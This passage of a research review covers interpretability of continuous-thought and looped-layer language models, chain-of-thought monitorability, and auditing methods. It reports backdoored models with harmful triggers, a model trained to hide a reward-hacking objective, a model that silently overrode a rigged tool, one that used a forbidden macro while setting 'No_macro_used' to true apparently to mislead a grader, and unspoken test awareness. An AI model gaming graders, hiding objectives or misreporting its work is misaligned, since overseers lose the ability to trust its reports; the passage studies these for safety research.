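The researchers also tested whether the model's answers depend on its thoughts. They changed one number in a question so that it had a different answer, ran the model on the changed version, and inserted the resulting thought into the model's run on the original question. For example, a question says that Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and asks how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21, but it would be 19 if Ann were 8. If the model relies on its thought, it should answer 19 to the original question when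 given the thought from the changed version. The last two columns cover only pairs in which the change affects an intermediate result. Coconut and CODI have no decoder, so the researchers read their thoughts through the unembedding.

| Model | Answer follows the inserted thought | Same, if the model solves both versions | Decoded thought shows the changed values | Shows them, and the answer follows |
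|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 97.2% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 19.2% | 44.7% | 6.4% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 68.4% | 24.8% | 16.1% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7% | 91.4% | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3% | 76.1% | 81.5% | 41.8% |

Coconut's thoughts often showed the changed values when its answers didn't reflect them. CODI's answers followed the thought more often, but the readout often didn't show why. FLaRe's decoded text was more reliable. When its answer followed the inserted thought, the text showed the changed values over 90% of the time. But in about 40% of pairs, the text showed a changed value and the answer didn't follow, mostly because the thought contained an error after that value.

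The decoder may also correct errors in the thoughts it decodes. It is a 3-billion-parameter model that writes one token at a time, and its text reached the right answer for 62.6% of the questions, 3.5 percentage points more than the latent-reasoning model's own answers. As with verbalisers, some of the reasoning in the text may come from the decoder.

In the second stage, FLaRe is rewarded for correct answers on new questions that come with answers but no written solutions. This raised its accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1%, but also taught it to rely more on the question and less on the thoughts, which a person can read. On pairs where it could solve both versions, its answers followed the inserted thought less often than after the first stage. When given a thought from an unrelated question, the first-stage model got 5.9% right and the second-stage model got 21.6% right.

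### How much of the disagreement remains

These studies conflict largely because they use different tasks. On the logic puzzles, removal tests consistently show that fine-tuned models hardly need their thoughts, so the claim that the models use them to search doesn't hold up. On arithmetic, removing, patching and inserting thoughts all show that the thoughts have some influence, and many intermediate results can be read from them.

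Training also partly explains how much a model depends on its continuous thoughts. Shallow models trained from scratch depend on these thoughts to solve a kind of puzzle that fine-tuned GPT-2 solves without them. If a model has also been trained to answer immediately, it gains little from continuous thoughts, even on arithmetic.

The studies also use different criteria for faithfulness. Chang and colleagues call thoughts faithful because they resemble written steps, while Aswal and colleagues require an effect on the answer. A thought can resemble a written step but barely affect the answer if the model has another way to reach that answer. This may be common in larger models. In the tests by Shen and colleagues and by Ouali and colleagues, GPT-2 solves 19% of GSM8K problems without any reasoning, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama solves 39%.

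It is still unclear how often the readable steps are the ones that produced a particular answer. For Coconut, the results of inserting thoughts suggest this is rare. For CODI, the patching results are encouraging on fixed templates, but on more varied problems the readout often doesn't match the answer.

### Detecting harmful reasoning in thoughts

Safety researchers want to detect harmful plans, which are unlikely to show up as a single number. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) built a set of 12,000 everyday moral dilemmas, each with one moral and one immoral line of reasoning, and trained a GPT-2 Coconut model on 10,000 of them. When a prompt contained an "arming" trigger, the training example paired immoral reasoning with a moral action. A second "release" trigger allowed an immoral action only when the arming trigger was also present.

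| Triggers in the prompt | Moral actions |
|---|---|
| Neither | 94.2% |
| Arming only | 91.7% |
| Release only | 93.8% |
| Both | 12.4% |

The second row is the difficult case because the model has been armed but behaves well. Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested them on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with neither. Accuracy was 89.4% on the first thought and fell with each later thought, to 58.3% on the sixth, where guessing would give 50%. Ramjee concludes that the model plans the harmful action early and then suppresses it, and that monitoring should focus on the first thoughts.

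A simpler explanation is that the probe detects only a trace of the arming trigger, which appears in just one of the two groups of prompts in each comparison. Such a probe would pass the test, and the trace could easily fade over six thoughts. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a model that reaches the same harmful reasoning without a fixed trigger. Ramjee acknowledges that naturally arising misalignment may look different, and that a model this small may not be representative.

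### What small models can show about larger ones

Each of these designs connects its thoughts to written reasoning. Coconut's thoughts have to support the remaining written steps, CODI's have to reproduce the effect of a written solution, and FLaRe's are encodings of one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the readability they found may result from this training, and that their methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Even in models trained on written solutions, readability can decline with size. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the share of Coconut's solutions they could reconstruct fell by up to 49 percentage points, although CODI's changed by no more than eight.

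The tasks also make the thoughts easier to interpret. A grade-school problem has a few intermediate results, most of them numbers with their own tokens, and the experimenters know the right ones in advance. They would have no such list of expected results for a plan to deceive someone. The successes therefore show that existing tools can work on continuous thoughts when the steps are short and familiar. They provide little evidence that the tools would work on a model that has learned from rewards alone to carry out long tasks in its thoughts.

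The negative results are just as hard to generalize. Fine-tuned GPT-2 can solve ProsQA puzzles without its continuous thoughts, but a model that faced a task too long for a single forward pass and couldn't write out its steps would have to do the work in its thoughts. The closest examples are the two-layer models trained from scratch, whose performance collapses when the thoughts are removed. These models are tiny, and the thoughts have mattered least in the models closest in size to commercial ones.

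## Models that loop their layers

Looped models have come closer to commercial use than continuous-thought models. Since early 2025, the largest published ones have grown from 3.5 billion to 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI has reportedly built GPT-6 Astra with looped layers.

### Entry layers, a shared block and exit layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers. Two entry layers, P, turn the input text x into vectors e. A shared block of four layers, R, then runs r times, and two exit layers, C, turn the result into probabilities p for the next token:

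$$e=P(x),\qquad s_i=R(e,\,s_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,r,\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

The state s is the activation passed from one round to the next, and it starts as random noise. The block also receives e in every round. Without e, a process that reached the same result from any starting state would do so whatever the question was. With 32 rounds, an activation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

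During training, the software draws the number of rounds, r, at random for each small batch of text. r averages about 32, with many smaller values and a few much larger ones. To save memory, training adjusts the shared block using only the last eight rounds. After training, whoever runs the model chooses r, and Geiping and colleagues went up to 64. The model can also stop early, once two successive rounds give almost the same probabilities for the next token. With this rule, it ran an average of 3.5 more rounds on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

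A model doesn't automatically learn to use its loops. In one failed training run, Huginn learned to ignore the state, and its predictions were no better after 32 rounds than after one. The successful version solved 34.8% of GSM8K problems with 32 rounds and none with one. It wrote out its reasoning in both cases, so the loops improved the written steps rather than replacing them.

### What passes from one token to the next

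Unlike a continuous-thought model, Huginn normally discards its final state after each token and starts the next one from noise. It can still use attention to read what earlier positions stored, but unless rounds share cache space, a result from the last round can reach the first round of a later token only through the written token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) also points out that loops don't lengthen the sequence, whereas each continuous thought takes up a position in it.

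This difference can disappear without retraining. Geiping and colleagues started each token from the final state of the previous one instead of from noise, so information can return to the first round without passing through the words. Huginn still worked and needed one or two fewer rounds to settle. It is unclear how much information gets through, because they also found that the state follows similar paths from different starting values. The inherited state may therefore save time without affecting the result much.

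### What looping gains over adding layers

Running four layers twice takes about as much computation as running eight different layers once, but the model has to store only half as many weights. Saunshi and colleagues compared the two options by running a four-layer model up to 12 times and training ordinary models of different depths. In both cases, accuracy followed the same kind of curve, where D is the number of layers an activation passes through:

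$$\text{accuracy}=\alpha\log D+\beta$$

On basic reasoning tasks, α was 1.19 times as large for loops as for added layers, so looping helped slightly more.

Looped models have fewer weights in which to store facts. When Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a relevant fact along with each science question, its score rose from 38.2% to 49.2%. This roughly halved its gap with OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters that was given the same facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Ouro, a pair of models that run their whole stack of layers four times. Ouro matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks, and controlled experiments showed that its advantage came from using knowledge better, not from storing more of it.

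### Why loop counts have fallen

| Model | Parameters | Stored layers | Loops | Layers an activation passes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (February 2025) | 3.5 billion | 8, of which 4 loop | About 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use | 132 with 32 loops |
| Ouro (October 2025) | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro, larger version | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |
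| Loopie (July 2026) | 20 billion, 2 billion of them active per token | 27 | 2 | 54 |

Looping saves weights but not computation, which is usually what limits the training of a large model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that Huginn with 32 loops should be compared with an ordinary model with 112 billion parameters. The logarithmic curve makes many loops look even less attractive, because each equal gain in accuracy requires doubling the computation. If going from one loop to two improves accuracy by some amount, getting the same improvement again takes four loops, and then eight.

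Gao and colleagues designed Loopie to compete with ordinary models at a similar training time. They started from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and 48 layers, halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. This freed memory, which let the hardware process larger batches more efficiently. They used the time saved to make the model wider and slightly deeper. Loopie overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion training tokens. The two took about the same time per training step, but Loopie performed roughly 42% more calculations, so part of its advantage comes from using the hardware better. They chose two loops because that number gave looping its largest benefit relative to adding layers.

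Loopie also loops in a different order. Huginn and Ouro run all the looped layers before repeating them (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3), while Loopie repeats each layer before moving on (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). On a smaller Loopie model, Loopie's order did worse than the other at first but moved ahead after about 1.2 trillion tokens.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) also found that two passes gave the best trade-off and retained about 75% of an ordinary transformer's token efficiency. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), every loop still adds to the delay before the next token after training, and a standard cache stores separate data for each loop. With 32 loops, Huginn's four shared layers need as much cache as 128 ordinary layers of the same size.

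Two loops may not remain the best choice. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a model with four or five loops matched an ordinary model twice its size on reasoning tasks with the same training compute, although it did worse overall. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) tests up to six loops at roughly equal compute. The experiments differ so much in their models, data and budgets that *Looped Transformers* (2026), a review of the field, reports each result with its own baseline and doesn't rank the designs.

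### States that settle into a cycle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined how the state changes as a block of layers repeats. They looked for fixed points, states that another run of the block leaves unchanged. They proved that if the block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it does too, though the layers' fixed points can differ.

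For example, suppose a block has two layers and its state is a single number. The first layer halves the number and adds 3, and the second layer halves the result. Starting from 10, repeating the block gives 8, 4, 5, 2.5, 4.25 and 2.125. The first layer's output approaches 4 and the second's approaches 2, so the state settles into a repeating cycle. The 3 represents the input e. If it were 6, the outputs would approach 8 and 4, and without it they would shrink to zero whatever the question was.

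Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems for up to 128 rounds. Huginn, Parcae (a smaller model) and a looped conversion of Llama 3.2 1B all settled quickly into such cycles, while Ouro's state kept drifting. In the three that settled, each layer's attention patterns also became nearly constant from one round to the next.

Each round of a looped model often resembles a complete pass through an ordinary model. Linear probes for the correct answer to science questions work best in the middle of the looped block, while predictions of the next token improve towards its end. Ouro has no separate exit layers, and in its later rounds the early layers partly undo the previous round's prediction before the later layers rebuild it. Huginn doesn't resemble any known ordinary model in how its attention spreads across the text, but probes on its activations improve for about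 ten rounds and then level off.

Geiping and colleagues had seen more complicated behaviour in Huginn. At some tokens, such as the "3" in a problem about a "3 egg omelette", the state seemed to move in orbits, and at others it drifted in one direction. They suggested that the model might use orbits for arithmetic and drift for counting rounds. Blayney and colleagues found that such tokens are rare, making up about 0.02% of the tokens in GSM8K questions, or 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of orbits. The percentages depend on the thresholds used to detect these tokens.

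A state that has settled no longer changes, so running the block again adds no reasoning steps. On tokens where the state settles early, Huginn's reasoning is therefore shorter than its 132 layers suggest. But if a looped model had learned longer chains of reasoning, its state might settle later or not at all. Blayney and colleagues don't know whether settling helps or hurts reasoning.

### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

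Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tried to read the steps of simple calculations from Huginn's loops. They gave the model problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately and ran the loop for 16 rounds. At each layer they read the activation with the logit lens and with what they named the coda lens, which passes the activation through Huginn's two exit layers before the unembedding.

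The results depended heavily on the layer and the lens. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave almost only numbers. After the first layer, the logit lens gave many numbers and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". The fourth layer's output goes both to the exit layers and back to the start of the block, which may be why it looks so different from the others.

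Lu and colleagues then studied 67 problems that Huginn had solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the results are 6 and 7. If the model calculated one step at a time over several rounds, the intermediate result should move up the ranking before the final one. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few rounds, and the final result was usually ahead. In most examples, the two switched places at around the sixth round, and Lu and colleagues don't know why.

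This is only weak evidence that Huginn doesn't reason in steps. The main comparison for each lens used one layer per round, so it would miss a model that did both steps within a single round of four layers. Huginn also solved only 19% of the full set of problems, so it may not be good enough at arithmetic to have clear steps. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their lenses could miss reasoning that is spread out, and suggest trying activation patching next.

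Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with four rounds of looping, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. Looping beyond 32 rounds made practically no difference, and the model remained far less accurate than it was with written reasoning.

### Whether repeated weights make a model easier to read

Looped models have fewer weights to study, and in those whose state settles, each layer keeps a stable role. A probe trained on one layer after the state has settled should therefore also work in later rounds. Huginn was trained to answer after different numbers of rounds, so an investigator can also stop it after any round and use its own exit layers to get its next-token prediction. The logit lens, in contrast, applies the unembedding to activations it was never trained to decode. Stopping Huginn early shows its current prediction, but that may not include the intermediate results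 it used.

Other features of looped models make them harder to read. Before the state settles, the same layer can receive very different activations in successive rounds, and any new reasoning has to happen in these early rounds. In Ouro, these differences persist. A researcher patching a looped model has to specify the round as well as the layer and position, because changing the weights would affect every round. An attribution graph would need separate nodes for each round, so it would be no smaller than one for an ordinary model of the same depth.

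For a given depth, then, looping probably doesn't make a model much easier or harder to monitor. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that a 32-layer model looped twice is slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model, because repeated weights restrict what it can compute. None of the studies above tested this by applying the same methods to looped and ordinary models that are otherwise similar. Blayney and colleagues nevertheless warn that moving reasoning from text into loops makes it harder to interpret and control, and call for more research before developers deploy such systems at scale.

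### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make less of the model's thinking visible. An anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth. According to the essay on Astra's architecture, the article compared OpenAI's approach to Huginn's and said that OpenAI was limiting use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

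According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt thought this could be the biggest setback for AI safety so far, if the report was accurate. Several other experts were less worried about Astra itself, but told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might normalize the technique and that other companies would then take it further.

Jakub Pachocki replied the next day that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that all of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. He did not say whether Astra loops its layers, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to his statement. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of this exchange had written the 2025 paper on monitorability together.

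### Ordinary depth or an adjustable dial

If Pachocki's figure is right, one can regard Astra as an ordinary model of moderate depth that reuses its weights. A model that runs 50 layers four times is as deep as one with 200 different layers. The published models support this view. Loopie's activations pass through 54 layers, compared with 48 in the ordinary model it competed with. Looping can therefore mainly save memory, with little effect on how much a model can do before it writes a token. The essay's guess is that Astra has three or four loops.

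Greenblatt answered that Pachocki's statement would still be true if OpenAI had set Astra to use few loops and could easily increase the number. Adding layers to an ordinary model means training new weights, but a looped model can run its existing layers more times. Greenblatt adds that a developer could do most of the training with few loops, which takes less compute, and then briefly fine-tune the model to use more. For this reason, he thinks a looped model is much more likely than an ordinary one to reach a depth of 10,000 serial operations.

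How well a model handles extra rounds depends on how it was trained. Ouro gets worse when it runs for more rounds than it did in training. Huginn remains stable, but it gains almost nothing from more than 32 rounds when it has to answer GSM8K problems immediately. Blayney and colleagues tested one cause directly in models with 140 million parameters. They fixed the fraction of the state that carries over directly to the next round and trained the models with at most 16 rounds. With a fraction of 0.25, predictions stayed consistent beyond 16 rounds, but with a fraction of 1 they got worse. A stable design therefore lets a model run extra rounds without getting worse, though it won't necessarily improve. None of these results rules out Greenblatt's scenario of a small amount of fine-tuning, and they come from models far smaller than Astra.

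Even a factor of two in depth could matter. The essay cites a tentative estimate from Ward and colleagues' work that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the horizon about six times as long. The essay's author expects loops to help less than new layers. The essay also cites a rough calculation that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one benchmark. The two estimates are for different abilities, and neither comes from looped models. Pachocki's comparison is also hard for outsiders to interpret, because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model. Irving's objection that limits in the hundreds of layers guarantee little would apply to both GPT-4 and Astra.

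Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that competitors might go further "even if OpenAI doesn’t", and urged him to help establish an industry-wide standard for monitorability. The falling loop counts in published models are somewhat reassuring, but they reflect the compute that pretraining requires. According to the essay, recurrent designs become more practical as developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning.

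### What OpenAI has disclosed since

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote on 6 September that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI has to supervise, and this blurs the boundary it tries to keep around the unsupervised reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
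- Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they don't reason in writing.

The essay doesn't mention looping. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's system card called the drop in monitorability "substantial". But OpenAI stated that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

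OpenAI's November study of monitorability listed some architectural changes among the causes of better reasoning without a written chain of thought (CoT), so looping may have contributed to Astra's much higher no-CoT scores. Greenblatt had asked for more specifics, including whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at a much greater depth and whether the design would make it natural to increase the number of loops in future models. Pachocki didn't answer either question in the statement or the essay.

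## Checking the readings against planted answers and in audits of released models

Nobody has a list of the steps that GPT-6 Astra, or any other commercial model, goes through before it writes a word, so a researcher who reads "Texas" or "reward" from an activation can't look up whether the reading is right. A false reading may be just as plausible as a true one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because the researchers hadn't corrected for the number of tests they ran. Probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and even causal analyses have similarly produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

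Meloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against definite alternatives. Such a test needs evidence from outside the reading. Researchers can get this evidence by planting the answer in a model, or by auditing a released model and looking for other evidence that supports the reading.

### Networks compiled from known programs

The most exact way to plant an answer is to calculate a network's weights from a program instead of training them. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler, Tracr, that does this. It takes a short program written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Tracr turns operations on a single token into MLPs and operations that gather information from other tokens into attention heads.

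Suppose Tracr compiles a program that calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "x a x b", an MLP marks the tokens 1, 0, 1 and 0. An attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Tracr gives each variable its own labelled coordinates in the residual stream, so researchers know where the marks are and which head averages them. A method for finding circuits is wrong if it picks out a different head.

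A later compiler, ALTA (Shaw and colleagues, 2024), can also express loops. It compiles programs into transformers that reuse the same layer, so it could supply answer keys for looped models.

Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and their variables don't overlap in superposition unless someone compresses them afterwards. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains networks to follow a known program. The training software replaces one variable in the program with its value from a different input, patches the network component assigned to that variable in the same way, and adjusts the weights until the two outputs match. It also patches components that should play no part, and trains the network so that this doesn't change the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, but researchers still know the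 circuit.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a wider set of tasks that includes ordinary language models. SAE features were no better than the activations' original coordinates at locating variables, and distributed alignment search did best. But in an ordinary model, the variables come from researchers' hypotheses about how the model does the task. A high score therefore shows that a method's results match a hypothesis, which is weaker evidence than matching a program that someone built into the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that distributed alignment search exaggerates effects.

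### A model trained to hide its objective

Hiding a motive is very different from sorting a list or checking brackets. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The model first read invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 things that all reward models wrongly prefer. Some were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing why.

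Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, did not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the auditor. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models; noticing a habit, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, wasn't enough. In a typical win with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, ran the NLA across the answer and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

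According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for reward-model bias in general. Both the SAE and the NLA had been trained only on generic text, and in earlier experiments SAEs had helped auditors only when the SAEs had been trained on data that included the invented documents.

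NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but made no difference to agents that could search only the pretraining data. The pretraining-only agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse than them because they assumed the fault came from a later stage of training and mostly looked there. NLAs mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

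An auditor of a real model would lack some of the help these agents had. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the model being audited, so it had the invented study in its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLA training draws out this latent knowledge. That is useful to an auditor, but it is unclear how much of a successful description came from the activation and how much from the verbaliser's weights.

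*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens passed a similar test on two models with planted faults. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. These words fit the faults, but an investigator who didn't know the answers would still have to work out what "bias" referred to.

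### Verbalisers that answer from their own knowledge

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether verbalisers report anything that isn't already in the input text. It uses questions with known answers, such as the currency of a country or the sport an athlete plays. It compares Patchscopes and LIT, the fine-tuning method behind LatentQA, with the same language model reading the text and the question directly. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question.

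| Model | LIT, from activations | Patchscopes, from activations | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Access to the activations gave no overall advantage, even though Patchscopes was scored as correct if any of its many attempts at a question produced the answer. A good score on these questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser has read the answer from the target model. It may have recovered the word "Japan" from the activation and supplied the yen from its own training.

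To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question when it used activations from all the tokens. It matched Patchscopes on half the kinds of question when it used a single token's activation.

Li and colleagues also tested target models and verbalisers that knew different things. If only the target model has learned where a person named Alice comes from, a correct answer from the verbaliser has to come from the activation. If the verbaliser knows things the target doesn't, it can give answers the target couldn't. Verbalisers often answered from their own knowledge in such cases, and they could report what a target had added to the text only if both models knew similar things.

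Verbalisers also worked badly across model families. On the currency questions, LIT scored 79% when Llama described Llama's activations and 0% when Ministral described them. None of this work tested NLAs, but their verbalisers could make the same mistake.

Newer tests try to control exactly what an activation can contain. Dingeto fills in the blanks of two fixed templates, a story and a marketplace, and reads a description from the activation at a chosen point. By then, the model has read and kept some details, read and lost others, and not yet reached the rest. If the description correctly names a detail that comes later in the text, that answer can only be a guess.

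Bazzani and Mossing plant known concepts by adding directions for 58 concepts directly to the activations at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, at various strengths. However, the altered activations may differ from any the model would produce by itself, as Grant and colleagues found with other interventions.

Bazzani and Mossing also set up office tasks that Qwen can't complete because a tool is broken, and keep the cases where it makes up a result without disclosing this. They then check whether the NLA's descriptions show that Qwen represents the result as false. One description, for example, included the phrase "mock license records". But scores on this test varied so much between training runs that they didn't use it to compare versions of their method.

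### Why a planted mechanism may be easier to find

Planted mechanisms usually have clear boundaries. A compiled variable has its own coordinates, and the hidden objective came from documents that repeatedly described it in plain English. The model therefore had phrases such as "reward model" available for the idea the auditors were looking for. A motive that developed gradually, because many different answers earned high scores, might have no name and no single representation, so a verbaliser or a vocabulary lens would have much less to detect.

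Learned mechanisms also tend to have backups. In GPT-2, ordinary training produced attention heads that compensate for one another, which hides the effect of removing any one of them. A recently planted behaviour may depend on fewer parts, though that would vary with the training method. A trigger can also leave a trace that has little to do with the behaviour it causes, and Ramjee's probe may have detected such a trace instead of harmful reasoning.

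Auditors in a game also know there is something to find. In a real audit, most suspicious words will have innocent explanations, and an investigator has to decide when to stop looking.

These arguments are plausible, but nobody can measure the difference directly without knowing the answers for learned mechanisms too. Some planted faults may even be harder to find than natural ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, although other tools can detect the trigger in its activations. The model with the hidden objective was also trained to conceal it, while a model with a natural flaw might not have learned to hide it.

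### Wrong languages and a rigged calculator

Anthropic used NLAs in its 2026 pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, as if the model already represented the user as a native Russian speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

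Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted language names in the descriptions of five such conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The mentions are therefore unlikely to be random inventions.

The researchers suspected that some foreign prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, which would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. They searched the data and found examples like this. The search is a good independent check because it doesn't use the activations and because the researchers had specified what kind of error to look for. Retraining the model without those examples to see whether the problem disappears would be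 an even more direct test.

In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result.

An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92 when the model answered. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph confirms where the number came from but doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

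The evidence about intent is even weaker in a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a training task prohibited macros, but the model used one and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true in its script. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, while the model's own text mentioned neither. The script shows that the model did use a macro, but the claim that it meant to mislead a grader rests mainly on the NLA, because the supporting experiment was on a different model, Opus 4.6. In that experiment, editing "reward" to "penalty" changed whether the model chose odd or even numbers.

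### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without writing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe them. They counted a response as test-aware if at least one description referred to an evaluation. A language model graded the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

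Anthropic reports signs of test awareness in 16% of cases from a destructive coding evaluation, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations from claude.ai. The NLA also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as a rough noise level. Ten of the 16 evaluations they tested had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

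The rates depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers read. If each description has a probability q of mentioning a test, independently of the others, the chance of flagging a response is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

With a q of 0.1%, the rule would flag about 5% of responses, and with a q of 0.35%, it would flag 16%. Reading 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the 16% to about 50%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare situations.

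To check the measure further, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. NLA-measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. They also steered the model with a direction obtained without the NLA, by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't. Steering towards awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.

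The rewriting experiment can't establish whether the target model recognised a test or only the verbaliser did. The verbaliser is a version of Claude and knows what exam questions and SWE-bench problems look like. If it inferred from an activation that the text was an exam question, it could mention a test even if the target model had not recognised one. Rewriting the question would remove the clue in either case. The steering experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the activations but not the prompt, though the model's responses may change too.

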